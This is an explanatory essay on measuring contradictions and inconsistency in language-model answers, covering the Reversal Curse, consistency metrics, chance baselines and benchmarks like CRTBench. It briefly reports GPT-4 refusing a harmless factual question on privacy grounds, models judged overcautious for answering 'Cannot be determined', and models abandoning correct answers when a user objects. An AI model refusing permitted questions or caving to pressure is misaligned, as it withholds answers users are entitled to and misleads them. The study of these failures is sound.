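# Contradictory Answers from Language Models to Equivalent and Entailed Questions

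## What counts as a contradiction between a model's answers?

A language model's answers to related questions are not always consistent. The model may accept both a statement and its denial, or it may get a fact right and then fail on another question that the same fact settles. The best-known example comes from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but failed to name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was.

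The Decoder's *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son* repeated the test and got the same failure, although GPT-4's answer gave the "privacy of non-public persons" as a reason. GPT-4 did connect the two names once both appeared in the same chat. The question probably no longer works as a test. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, a page from an online course, makes the reasonable guess that newer models have the reversed sentence in their training data, because people discussed the example so widely after September 2023.

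Did GPT-4 contradict itself? Strictly speaking, no, and the reason takes a little explaining.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a document, as OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes for GPT-4, and then train it further to improve its factual accuracy and behaviour. When a user types a question (the prompt), the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. No step in this process compares the new answer with answers the model gave in other conversations.

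A model answers using the text in front of it and its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusted. An ordinary conversation does not change the weights. If a user asks about Cruise's mother in one chat and Pfeiffer's son in another, the second chat starts with the same weights and none of the text from the first. Some products carry notes from one chat to the next, but they do so by putting the notes into the prompt. Without such notes, a model that gives incompatible answers in two chats has no access to the first answer when it gives the second, whereas a person who contradicts an answer they gave an hour earlier could at least have remembered it.

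Answers can also differ by chance. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most probable token. Above zero, it samples from the probability distribution, as *LLMbench* (2026) explains, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Even at zero the output can vary, which *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes to hardware effects such as concurrency in graphics processors. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

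### Some logical vocabulary

A contradiction is a relation between statements, which are true or false, so anyone comparing two answers first has to turn each into a statement. For example, "Yes" in reply to "Is a magpie a bird?" becomes "A magpie is a bird."

Two statements are *logically equivalent* if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. "The bakery is north of the bank" and "The bank is south of the bakery" are equivalent. So are "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother", because "is" here means "is the same person as". The terms in "Socrates is a man" can't be swapped this way, because "is" there means that Socrates belongs to a category.

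P *entails* Q if Q must be true whenever P is. "Lena has two daughters" entails "Lena has children", but the second does not entail the first, since Lena might have only sons. Equivalent statements entail each other.

The *contrapositive* of an if-then statement swaps its two halves and negates both. The contrapositive of "If it is Sunday, the library is closed" is "If the library is open, it is not Sunday", and the two are equivalent. "If it is not Sunday, the library is open" looks similar but does not follow, because the library may also close for holidays. Berglund and colleagues, suggesting relations for future work on reversal, pair "X implies Y" with "Not X implies not Y", which does not follow from it. A model that accepts the first and rejects the second has made no mistake, so anyone writing a consistency test has to check that one statement follows from the other before counting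 a mismatch as a contradiction.

The *negation* of a statement is true exactly when the statement is false. The negation of "All the shops are open" is "At least one shop is closed", which is a much weaker statement than "All the shops are closed".

A *contradiction* is a set of statements that cannot all be true. The simplest kind is a statement and its negation. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which Meta's LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" One of those answers must be wrong, and a reader can tell this without looking anything up.

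In another case from the same survey, Macaw, a question-answering model, answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?", yes to "Does a bird have wings?" and no to "Does a magpie have wings?" Any two of these answers are compatible, and all three together are contradictory only if "a bird has wings" means that every bird has wings. As a rough generalisation, the sentence allows exceptions, although a magpie would be an unlikely one.

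*Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a consistent system as one where no two statements contradict each other. The magpie answers would meet that definition on a literal reading. A better definition is that answers are *consistent* if they could all be true together, whether or not they are true. A model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia in every wording of the question is consistent but always wrong. *Accuracy* is a separate quantity, the share of questions that the model answers correctly, each counted by itself. Cheng and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that logically consistent models can be "directly verified for correctness", because a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but the absence of contradictions proves very little about whether the answers are right.

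### Contradictions and gaps

GPT-4 correctly answered a question about Cruise's mother but gave no answer about Pfeiffer's son. These responses do not contradict each other, because neither "I don't know" nor a refusal on privacy grounds makes a claim about Pfeiffer's children. In their tests of celebrities and parents, Berglund and colleagues told the model to reply "I don't know" when it had no answer. This failure is a *gap*, in which the model answers P correctly but gives no answer to something that P entails.

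Even if GPT-4 had given a wrong name for Pfeiffer's son, it would not have contradicted its first answer, since a woman can have more than one son. To contradict it, GPT-4 would have had to deny that Cruise was her son or claim that she had no children.

Much of the literature calls both failures inconsistency. Berglund and colleagues themselves present the Cruise case under the label "Inconsistent knowledge in GPT-4". Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition. Some authors tailor the term to their own experiment and others leave it undefined, and the definitions sometimes contradict one another. The logical types that the survey lists are at least clear:

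- *Negational* consistency requires opposite verdicts on texts with opposite meanings.
- *Symmetric* consistency requires the same verdict when two inputs trade places.
- *Transitive* consistency requires a model that accepts "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" to accept "X implies Z".
- *Semantic* consistency requires the same verdict on texts that mean the same.

But these types do not separate contradictions from failures to answer. A model that accepts both links of a transitive chain but answers "I don't know" when asked about the conclusion breaks the transitivity rule without contradicting itself.

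A user who gets "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but a user who gets one half of a contradiction has no warning that it may be the false half. Gaps are also unavoidable in general, since nobody who learns the rules of chess knows everything that follows from them. The gap in the Cruise case is striking because the missing step is so short.

A test's format can also turn a gap in a model's knowledge into a contradiction. If a test accepts only yes or no, a model with nothing useful to go on must guess, and some guesses will contradict its other answers. Macaw's "no" about the magpie's wings may be such a guess, but the three answers alone aren't enough to tell.

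### Facts in context and facts in the weights

The Decoder's journalist saw GPT-4 fail when it had to recall the link between mother and son from training, and succeed when both names were in the chat. Berglund and colleagues tested the same contrast under controlled conditions using *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on sentences about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", so the model could not have learned the facts elsewhere. When they then gave the description and asked for the name, accuracy was about 0%. In a separate test, they put each sentence into the prompt with three worked examples and asked the model to reverse it. GPT-3 models of four sizes did this correctly 97 to 100% of the time.

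Both tests require the same logical step, but the premise is in a different place in each. Information is *in context* if it is in the text the model is reading when it answers, and *in the weights* if training stored it in the parameters. *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, by Berglund, Tong and colleagues, is a forum post that reproduces the paper's introduction. In the discussion under it, a co-author calls reasoning from these two kinds of information in-context and out-of-context reasoning, and argues that models can be human-like at the first without being human-like at the second.

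Most of the evidence on contradictory answers falls into two groups, depending on whether the model was given the relevant facts in context or had to recall them from its weights. A model that fails on facts in context had all the information it needed but handled the text incorrectly. A model that fails on facts in its weights may be unable to retrieve them from the direction the question requires, or training may never have stored them in a usable form. It may still reason well about text in its context.

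Inference in context can still be difficult. Reversing a sentence takes one step, but other problems take several. Cheng and colleagues give this example: metals conduct electricity, whatever is made of iron is metal, and nails are made of iron, so is it true that nails cannot conduct electricity? On FOLIO, a collection of logic problems with their premises supplied, LLaMA-13B scored 33.63%, while guessing among true, false and unknown would give 33.33%. LLaMA-13B is a small model from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a model can be given every premise and still do no better than chance.

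A test of whether a model has stored a fact in its weights must keep the answer out of the model's context. *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse*, a set of instructions posted online, therefore tells the reader to check first that the model can name a celebrity's parent, and then to ask for the parent's child in a separate dialogue that doesn't mention the child's name. In a single chat, the model could find the child's name in the earlier exchange, which is much easier than recalling it.

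A model can also move facts from its weights into context by itself. A *chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, and a *reasoning model* is one that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought first. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) gives an example in which the question asks for the name of a fictitious free-diver who swam with the Kraken. The model writes down one remembered person after another (an architect of a floating city, a hoverboard racer, a mystery novelist, the first person on Mars) and rejects each because the description does not match. It recalls each fact starting from the name, then compares the description with the question in its written reasoning. One successful trace shows that this method can work, but not how often. A finding that models cannot draw some inference still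 means little unless one knows whether they were free to write before answering.

### Random variation, and giving way to the user

Two replies can be worded differently and still give the same answer, so a difference in wording is not necessarily a contradiction. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when the same prompt was repeated at temperature zero, GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text. These figures count different wordings, so they don't measure how often the answer changed. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* reports that GPT-5's success rate stayed close to 96% across three runs of one task.

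Randomness can be mistaken for inconsistency. Suppose a model answers yes to a question 70% of the time under either of two wordings. If we ask once with each wording, the answers will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, even though the wording has no effect. Only repeated trials of each wording can reveal this. Novikova and colleagues therefore separate tests that reword the input from tests that resample the output, and warn that a high temperature can inflate the inconsistency found by resampling. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the random variation by holding the prompt, source texts and system settings fixed.

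A model may also drop an answer because the user objects to it. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, replied "You are wrong!" to every answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 of its 131 correct answers, while Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 14 of its 169. This behaviour belongs in a separate category because the objection adds new text to the prompt, so the model is no longer answering the same question under the same conditions. It also seems to have a separate origin. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found it largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version they tested that had gone through further training. Some changes of answer under pressure are improvements. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that models with room to finish their reasoning correct their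 mistakes more than they abandon correct answers.

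## How is inconsistency measured and separated from ordinary error?

A model that gets some questions wrong will sometimes contradict itself, because one wrong answer among several related ones is enough. A contradiction rate of 15%, for example, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often ordinary errors would produce contradictions in a model with the same accuracy.

### Three ways to count

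*Pairwise agreement* is the simplest measure. Researchers ask one question in n wordings, compare each answer with every other, and report the share of pairs that match. Since n wordings make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the formula is:

pairwise agreement = matching pairs / (n(n − 1)/2)

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, applied this to BERT and similar early models, which fill in a missing word in a sentence. A consistent model should name the same channel after "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". They left out questions with several correct answers, since a model that names Albania as Greece's neighbour for one wording and Bulgaria for another is right both times. BERT-large, the larger version of BERT, gave matching answers for 61.1% of the pairs of wordings.

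*Family consistency* is stricter. A question family is a base question together with its controlled rewordings, each with a known correct answer, and the family passes only if the model gets every version right:

family consistency = families with every version right / all families

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, use this measure with five versions per family. If a model gets four of the five right, the family fails, although six of the ten pairs of answers match. Elazar and colleagues call the same measure "Consistent-Acc", a better name because the measure combines consistency with accuracy. A model that gets all five versions of a yes/no question wrong also fails, even though its five answers could all be true together.

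Neither measure suits entailment, because if P entails Q, a model may deny P and accept Q without contradicting itself. It goes wrong only when it accepts P, accepts that P implies Q, and denies Q. The *conditional violation* rate counts these failures among the cases where they could occur:

conditional violation = cases where the model accepts P and "P implies Q" but denies Q / cases where it accepts P and "P implies Q"

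*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduced the conditional violation rate and also computed a *global* rate, which divides violations by all cases. One of its rules was that if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. A BERT model broke this rule in 18.6% of all pairs, but in 60.3% of the pairs where it had reported a contradiction in at least one order. A model can lower its global rate by rarely accepting the premises. According to Cheng and colleagues, later work often reports the complement of the conditional rate as a consistency score.

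### A model that always says yes

A model that answers yes to every question has 100% pairwise agreement on equivalent wordings, and its conditional violation rate is zero because it accepts every entailed statement. But it contradicts itself on every pair of opposite questions, such as "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Is a magpie not a bird?" A model that always answers no also contradicts itself on every such pair, and its conditional violation rate is undefined because it never accepts a premise.

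Elazar and colleagues included a baseline of this kind. It always gave the most common answer for each type of fact, and was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate. *CAPE* (2025) found a milder pattern in models answering personality questionnaires. The models gave matching answers to similar items, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", but struggled to give opposite answers to "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". A tendency to agree with any statement would produce this result, though there may be other causes.

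A test of consistency therefore needs some pairs whose correct answers differ. Opposite comparisons ("Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?") also work if researchers check whether the model tends to give the same answer regardless of the question. Cheng and colleagues note that most correct answers in some standard tests are "no", so a model could get a high accuracy score by always answering "no". For these tests, researchers use the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true statements it accepts. A model that never answers "yes" gets an F1 of zero.

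### How many contradictions would ordinary errors produce?

If a model answers 100 pairs of yes/no questions whose correct answers are opposite, and is 90% accurate on both the first and second questions, it gets ten of each wrong. It contradicts itself only when exactly one answer in a pair is wrong, because it then gives the same answer to both questions. When both answers are wrong, they are still opposite, so the model is mistaken but does not contradict itself.

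The number of contradictions therefore depends on where the errors fall. If both sets of ten errors fall on the same ten pairs, there are no contradictions. If they fall on entirely different pairs, there are 20. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one question makes a mistake on the other neither more nor less likely, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. For accuracies a and b, this is:

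expected contradiction rate = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses the complement of this formula to calculate how often two independent observers would both be right or both be wrong. The paper compares image-recognition models with people, but the arithmetic is the same for two questions put to one model. The baseline contradiction rate falls as accuracy rises. At 95% accuracy, independent answerers match 90.5% of the time (*More Accurate, Less Human*, 2026), so the expected contradiction rate is 9.5%.

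A model with an 18% contradiction rate is no more consistent than two people, each 90% accurate, who answer one question each without conferring. If the model answered both questions from a single stored fact, its errors would coincide and the rate would be close to zero. A rate well below 18% is therefore evidence that the two answers are connected. A rate above 18% means that the errors fall on different pairs more often than chance would produce, as they do when a model tends to answer yes. Only a rate above 18% shows more than ordinary error, and in this example the rate can be at most two percentage points higher.

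Small tests cannot detect such a small excess. With 100 pairs and 10 errors on each side, if errors are independent, both answers will be wrong in one pair on average, and in no pairs about a third of the time. When there are no such pairs, the inconsistency rate reaches its maximum of 20%, so even that result could easily be due to chance. With 350 pairs and 35 errors on each side, chance would produce the maximum only about 2% of the time.

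Geirhos and colleagues put the comparison on a single scale with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed match rate − expected match rate) / (1 − expected match rate)

A match here means that both answers are right or both are wrong. Kappa is 1 if there are no contradictions, 0 if the errors are independent, and negative if contradictions exceed the baseline. In the 90% example it cannot go below (0.80 − 0.82)/0.18, or about −0.11. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, warn that kappa is unreliable near perfect accuracy. It is undefined if the model makes no errors, and exactly zero if it makes errors on only one of the two questions. It also cannot be high when the two accuracies differ a lot. The researchers recommend computing confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the test items, and found that these intervals could still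 be about 0.2 wide with 400 items.

Small error rates add up across a family of questions. If a model gets each of five versions right 98.9% of the time, independently, it gets all five right in 0.989⁵, or about 94.6%, of families. Even if no two errors fell in the same family, the figure could not drop below 94.5%. Gu and Chen report 98.9% accuracy on base questions but only 60.3% family consistency for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, so the model must have been less accurate on some of the rewordings. The gap does not show that the errors were distributed unusually across families.

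Testing for that requires multiplying the accuracies of the individual versions. Four versions at 98.9% and one at 75% would give about 72% under independence, so the one hard wording alone would explain a measured score of 72%. However, this baseline can hide a bias. If the correct answer to every base question is yes, a model that always says yes scores 100% on the base questions and 0% on their negations. The expected contradiction rate is then 100%, which matches the observed rate. If the correct answer to half the base questions is no, the model scores 50% on each side and the expected rate is 50%. The observed rate is still 100%, and the difference reveals the bias.

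The useful baseline for conditional violation is how often the model denies Q when it has *not* accepted both premises. A model that denies 10% of true conclusions, whether or not it accepts the premises, will have a conditional violation rate of 10%. Even a lower rate after accepting both premises may only mean that the model is more accurate on some topics than others.

Researchers can estimate how much of a model's error comes from wording by testing it on many wordings of each problem. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) average θ² + (1 − θ)² over all problems, where θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right. This average is the probability that the model gets two random wordings of a problem both right or both wrong. A model with 80% accuracy scores 100% if it solves 80%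 of problems in every wording and the rest in none, but 68% if it solves every problem in 80% of its wordings.

They tested this on problems that ask whether a new fact makes a claim more or less likely. For example, a bowling ball falling in the gutter makes a strike less likely. On problems drawn from image captions, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had a consistency score of 90.1% and an accuracy of 84.6%. If only wording had affected whether the model was right, the consistency score would have been about 74%. Based on these figures, wording accounts for roughly 38% of the variance in whether the model was right, and differences between the problems account for the rest.

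### Other sources of apparent inconsistency

Running each wording repeatedly makes it possible to subtract the effect of random sampling. If a model answers yes with probability p to one wording and q to an equivalent one, the rate of disagreement between the two wordings exceeds the average rate between repeated runs of the same wording by exactly (p − q)². For example, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, answers disagree 50% of the time between wordings and 34% within them, and the difference of 16 points is 0.4². Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute because a model split 51 to 49 will give the same answer every time, and a trivial change of wording can then flip that answer. A higher temperature does not always produce more violations. When *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5, GPT-3.5-turbo's probability forecasts showed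 more strong violations on negated questions (58.9%, up from 52.6%) but fewer on paraphrases (22.1%, down from 30.8%).

Ambiguous wording is harder to control for, because someone has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Elazar and colleagues asked graduate students to check a sample of their paraphrases, and they agreed with the intended label 95.5% of the time. In Srikanth and colleagues' study, one of the researchers checked every paraphrase in its context and rejected, for example, "The screen had wear and tear" as a paraphrase of a sentence about a torn phone lanyard. Answers to negative questions can also be ambiguous in English, because "No" in reply to "Is the ground not wet?" can mean that the ground is wet or that it isn't. Asking whether a statement is true or false avoids this.

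Wrong labels distort family scores the most. If 1% of the labels in a test were wrong, independently of each other, a perfect model would score only 95.1% on families of five. Gu and Chen checked their families by hand but did not measure how often separate checkers agreed. Contradiction counts are less vulnerable to wrong labels because they require only the logical relation between the questions, not the correct answers. Li and colleagues could therefore test their models on 100,000 unlabelled sentence triples, although a mistake about the relation would still make the result wrong.

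Allowing a model to answer "Cannot be determined" complicates scoring. If the premises leave a question open, that is the right answer to both the question and its negation, so a scorer who expects opposite answers will wrongly count a contradiction. If the premises settle the question, "Cannot be determined" is ambiguous. As a claim about what follows from the premises, it conflicts with a "yes" to an equivalent question, but if it means "I don't know", the model has only failed to answer. How abstentions are scored can therefore decide a result. In Gu and Chen's test, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort failed 40 families of questions about "all" and "some", and each of those families contained at least one wrong "Cannot be determined". Researchers should report abstentions separately, because leaving them out would make a model that abstains whenever a question is hard look more consistent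 than it is.

Software usually extracts the answers and can misread them. A program that takes the first "yes" or "no" it finds would record "No doubt about it, yes" as a no. Gu and Chen asked for a final line beginning "Answer:" and found only five replies their software could not classify, all from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. That count excludes replies that the software misclassified, which only a manual check of a sample would reveal.

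### Accurate but inconsistent, and the reverse

Accuracy limits inconsistency only when it is measured on every wording, since a model that does well on one may fail on all the others. The contradiction rate for a pair of wordings can never exceed the sum of their error rates. Consistency, however, does not limit the error rate. A simple word-counting model in Srikanth and colleagues' study was 100% consistent on one set of two-choice problems but got 52.4% of them right, barely better than guessing.

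Consistency and accuracy often rise together. BERT-large gave matching answers in 65.2% of pairs when at least one wording had produced the right answer, and in 48.1% when none had. Part of this gap is expected because such a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two wrong answers are less likely to match. Liang and colleagues propose a hypothesis they call "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness".

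Greater self-consistency may not mean fewer mistakes. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-validated mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance. This association does not show that consistency causes the mistakes, but a plausible explanation is that a model that consistently applies a wrong idea will repeat the same mistake across questions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) treats self-consistency and agreement with reality as separate goals and reports no effective method for achieving both.

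### Where the surveys disagree

Novikova and colleagues divide consistency into logical and nonlogical types. The nonlogical types include moral consistency, which requires a model to keep compatible values across situations, and norm consistency, which requires it to apply the same norms to similar cases. Cheng and colleagues cover only logical consistency, which they divide into negation, implication, transitivity, factuality and compositional consistency. The last requires a model not to contradict itself when it combines several facts or rules.

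Unlike the other items in that list, factuality measures accuracy, since Cheng and colleagues define it as alignment with real-world knowledge. Novikova and colleagues point out that in research on summaries, "factual consistency" usually means agreement with the source document, which may itself be wrong.

The surveys also differ on what a model has to be consistent with. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination, defines logical inconsistency as a contradiction inside a single response, so two incompatible answers in separate chats would not qualify. Liang and colleagues use "internal consistency" for agreement among repeated samples from a model, which can be whole answers, individual tokens or the model's internal activations. The meaning of "self-consistency" varies even more. Cheng and colleagues use it for reasoning that does not contradict itself. Liang and colleagues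 use it for a technique that samples several answers and takes a majority vote. One study in Novikova and colleagues' survey uses it for the stability of a model's explanations when the input changes.

These differences affect the scores. A model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia in every wording would score 100% on pairwise agreement and zero on family consistency for that question, and papers report both numbers as "consistency".

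## Does the answer survive a logically equivalent rewording?

Early language models often changed their answers after even a slight rewording. Elazar and colleagues tested this with ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or which company makes a product, with 2 to 20 patterns for each kind. The researchers filled the patterns with names from Wikipedia data, left a blank for the answer, and limited the model to answers of the right kind, such as places for a birthplace.

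On average, BERT-large got 48.1% of the facts right in the standard wording, but only 29.5% right in all the wordings tested. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but chose Madagascar for "is native to" and Luxembourg when the sentence called him a person born in the missing place. Consistency varied widely with the kind of fact. The model's answers matched for 92% of pairs of wordings about capital cities, but for only 44% of pairs about who owns what. BERT-large also changed its answer in 21.3% of pairs that had the same key words and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order.

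Some of these changes may be legitimate. Elazar and colleagues call their patterns "quasi-paraphrases", and a person can be born in a place without being native to it. But Pauw is not native to Madagascar under any reading of the phrase.

BERT-large got 65.7% of the facts right in at least one wording, 17.6 points more than with the standard wording alone. Some of the extra right answers will be lucky guesses, because the model had eight or nine attempts per fact on average and chose from a limited list of candidates. The full gain therefore shouldn't be treated as knowledge that the standard wording failed to reach.

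In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) tested language models on compound claims. If a model accepts "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and rejects "The Nile is in Asia", it should reject the two claims joined by "and" and accept them joined by "or". Swapping the order of the two claims should change neither answer. A researcher can check this without knowing which claims are true, because the model's verdicts on the parts determine what its verdict on the whole should be. They tested models including Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-4o, and concluded that such models lack logical consistency, particularly on complex claims.

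A model that labels every claim true passes all the "and" and "or" checks, and Ghosh and colleagues found one that does this. Their negation check also needs careful interpretation, because they replace the object of a claim instead of adding "not". "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is not the negation of "Canberra is the capital of Australia", since both would be false if the capital were Melbourne. A model that labels both false is wrong about Canberra but has not contradicted itself.

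### Controlled rewordings: CRTBench

Neither study isolates which logical operation makes a model change its answer. Gu and Chen designed CRTBench to do so. It has 350 question families and 1,750 questions, with 50 families in each of seven categories:

- propositional logic, which covers "and", "or" and "if";
- syllogisms;
- De Morgan's laws, by which "not both" means the same as "at least one not";
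- quantifiers, meaning "all" and "some";
- inferences that take several steps;
- nested negation;
- conditional fallacies, such as concluding that an animal must be a dog because it is a mammal and all dogs are mammals.

One family in propositional logic starts from the premises that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining. The base question is "Is the ground wet?", and the answer is yes. The four rewordings are:

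- *Contrapositive*: the first premise becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", and the answer is still yes.
- *Double negation*: the question becomes "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?", and the answer stays yes.
- *Negation flip*: the question becomes "Is the ground not wet?", which reverses the answer to no.
- *Passive voice*: the question becomes "Is the ground made wet?", and the answer is yes again.

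Some categories replace one of these with a De Morgan or quantifier rewording. Gu and Chen ran five models in April 2026, two of them at two settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Passive voice | Negation flip | Double negation | Contrapositive | Quantifier rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
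| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 84.6 | 72.4 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 98.0 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 99.0 | 92.3 | 95.4 | 93.4 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 94.0 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 94.3 | 98.6 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 83.1 |
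| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.0 |

Every model scored 100% on the De Morgan rewording except Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 96%. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini performed best overall.

Gu and Chen emphasise the 38.6-point gap between GPT-5.4-mini's base accuracy and its family consistency, and infer that models answer individual questions correctly while contradicting themselves across rewordings. Independent errors on each wording are a simpler explanation and fit the numbers about as well. Multiplying GPT-5.4-mini's rates for the four main rewordings (0.724 × 0.846 × 0.946 × 0.987) gives 0.57, close to the observed consistency of 0.603.

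This check is rough, partly because only about 240 of the 350 families have all four rewordings, and it depends on what the rates measure. Gu and Chen define each rate as the share of families in which the model got both the base question and the rewording right, but some of the figures are too high for that. At high effort, GPT-5.4 scored 95.4% on double negation across all 350 families but got only 92.9% of the base questions right. The figures do make sense if they measure how often the model's answer to the rewording agreed with its base answer, right or wrong. On that reading, multiplying the rates for the rewordings each family contains, averaging over the families, and multiplying by base accuracy gives about 59% for GPT-5.4-mini. The observed figure is 60.3%, with a margin of error of about five points.

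GPT-5.4-mini does contradict itself, answering yes to one wording and no to its equivalent, but the 38.6-point gap mostly reflects the difference between an easy wording and several harder ones. The same calculation gives about 75% for Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 86.9%, and about 82% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 89.4%. These two models' errors must fall in the same families more often than chance would produce, probably because some problems are hard in every wording.

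A contrapositive can be harder for a model because it changes the steps from premise to answer, even though the two premises are equivalent. In the rain example, the base version says that rain means a wet ground and that it is raining, so the model can apply the rule directly. The reworded version says that a dry ground means no rain, so the model has to reason backwards. A model can be good at the first kind of reasoning and poor at the second.

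Gu and Chen contrast these logical rewordings with surface rewordings, for which they use the passive voice. They apply their category names loosely. In a family about cats, the "contrapositive" question is whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect. In a family about dogs, the "passive" version begins "Being a dog is sufficient for being a mammal", which is not in the passive voice. I would therefore give more weight to the double negation results, because the operation is much the same in every printed example.

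On double negation, agreement with the base answer ranged from 84.6% for GPT-5.4-mini to 98.0% for o4-mini. The nested-negation category is harder because it stacks up to three negations. One example is "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" GPT-5.4 presumably knows that cats are mammals, so the difficulty is keeping track of the negations. Without reasoning, it got every version right in only 50% of the nested-negation families. High reasoning effort raised this to 94%. Telling the models to think step by step barely changed overall consistency, which stayed at 86.6% for GPT-5.4 and rose from 60.3% to 61.7% for GPT-5.4-mini.

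High effort also cut GPT-5.4's consistency on quantifier families from 92% to 20%. The model still failed 47 families in total, the same number as without reasoning, because gains elsewhere offset this loss. Nested negation accounted for 25 of the failures without reasoning, while quantifiers accounted for 40 at high effort. At high effort, the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, up from 5 without reasoning. Gu and Chen mark all of these answers wrong and call them overcautious.

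CRTBench's labels may explain some of the model's apparent errors. In traditional Aristotelian logic, "All unicorns have horns" entails "Some unicorns have horns". In modern logic it does not, because the "all" statement is true if there are no unicorns, whereas the "some" statement requires at least one. If a CRTBench question gives the premise that all A are B and asks whether some A are B, and the correct label is "yes", then "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer. Gu and Chen write that the model treated "valid universal/existential inferences as undetermined", which suggests that CRTBench includes such questions, but they print no family of quantifier questions, so this is a guess.

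Even if the guess is right, it doesn't account for all the failures. GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 38 of the 50 double negations but to only 24 of the 50 base questions. In at least 14 families, then, it gave a definite answer to the base question but not to its double negation, and those responses conflict whichever logic the labels are based on.

CRTBench's questions come from templates, Gu and Chen used a single prompt for the main results, and no independent annotators judged whether the wordings sound natural. Few people ask questions with double negatives, so a family consistency of 60.3% is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would meet a contradiction.

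### The same question in another language

A correct translation is also an equivalent rewording, and users produce translations all the time. Novikova and colleagues note that most consistency research is in English, but they list earlier studies in which models gave different facts, medical advice and political positions in different languages.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) asked eight open models to judge 1,500 claims true or false in eight languages. Because the models had to choose, opposite verdicts on the same claim are contradictions. Of the claims that the models judged correctly in English, they got 15.7% wrong in other languages. The verdicts were still related across languages, because accuracy outside English was about 73%, and unrelated verdicts would have put that figure at about 27%.

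The gap was widest in small models. Ahmad and colleagues measure the probability that a model scores a random true claim above a random false one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic. But a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations in Arabic scored 0.871, so the activations contained information that the model's answers did not reflect.

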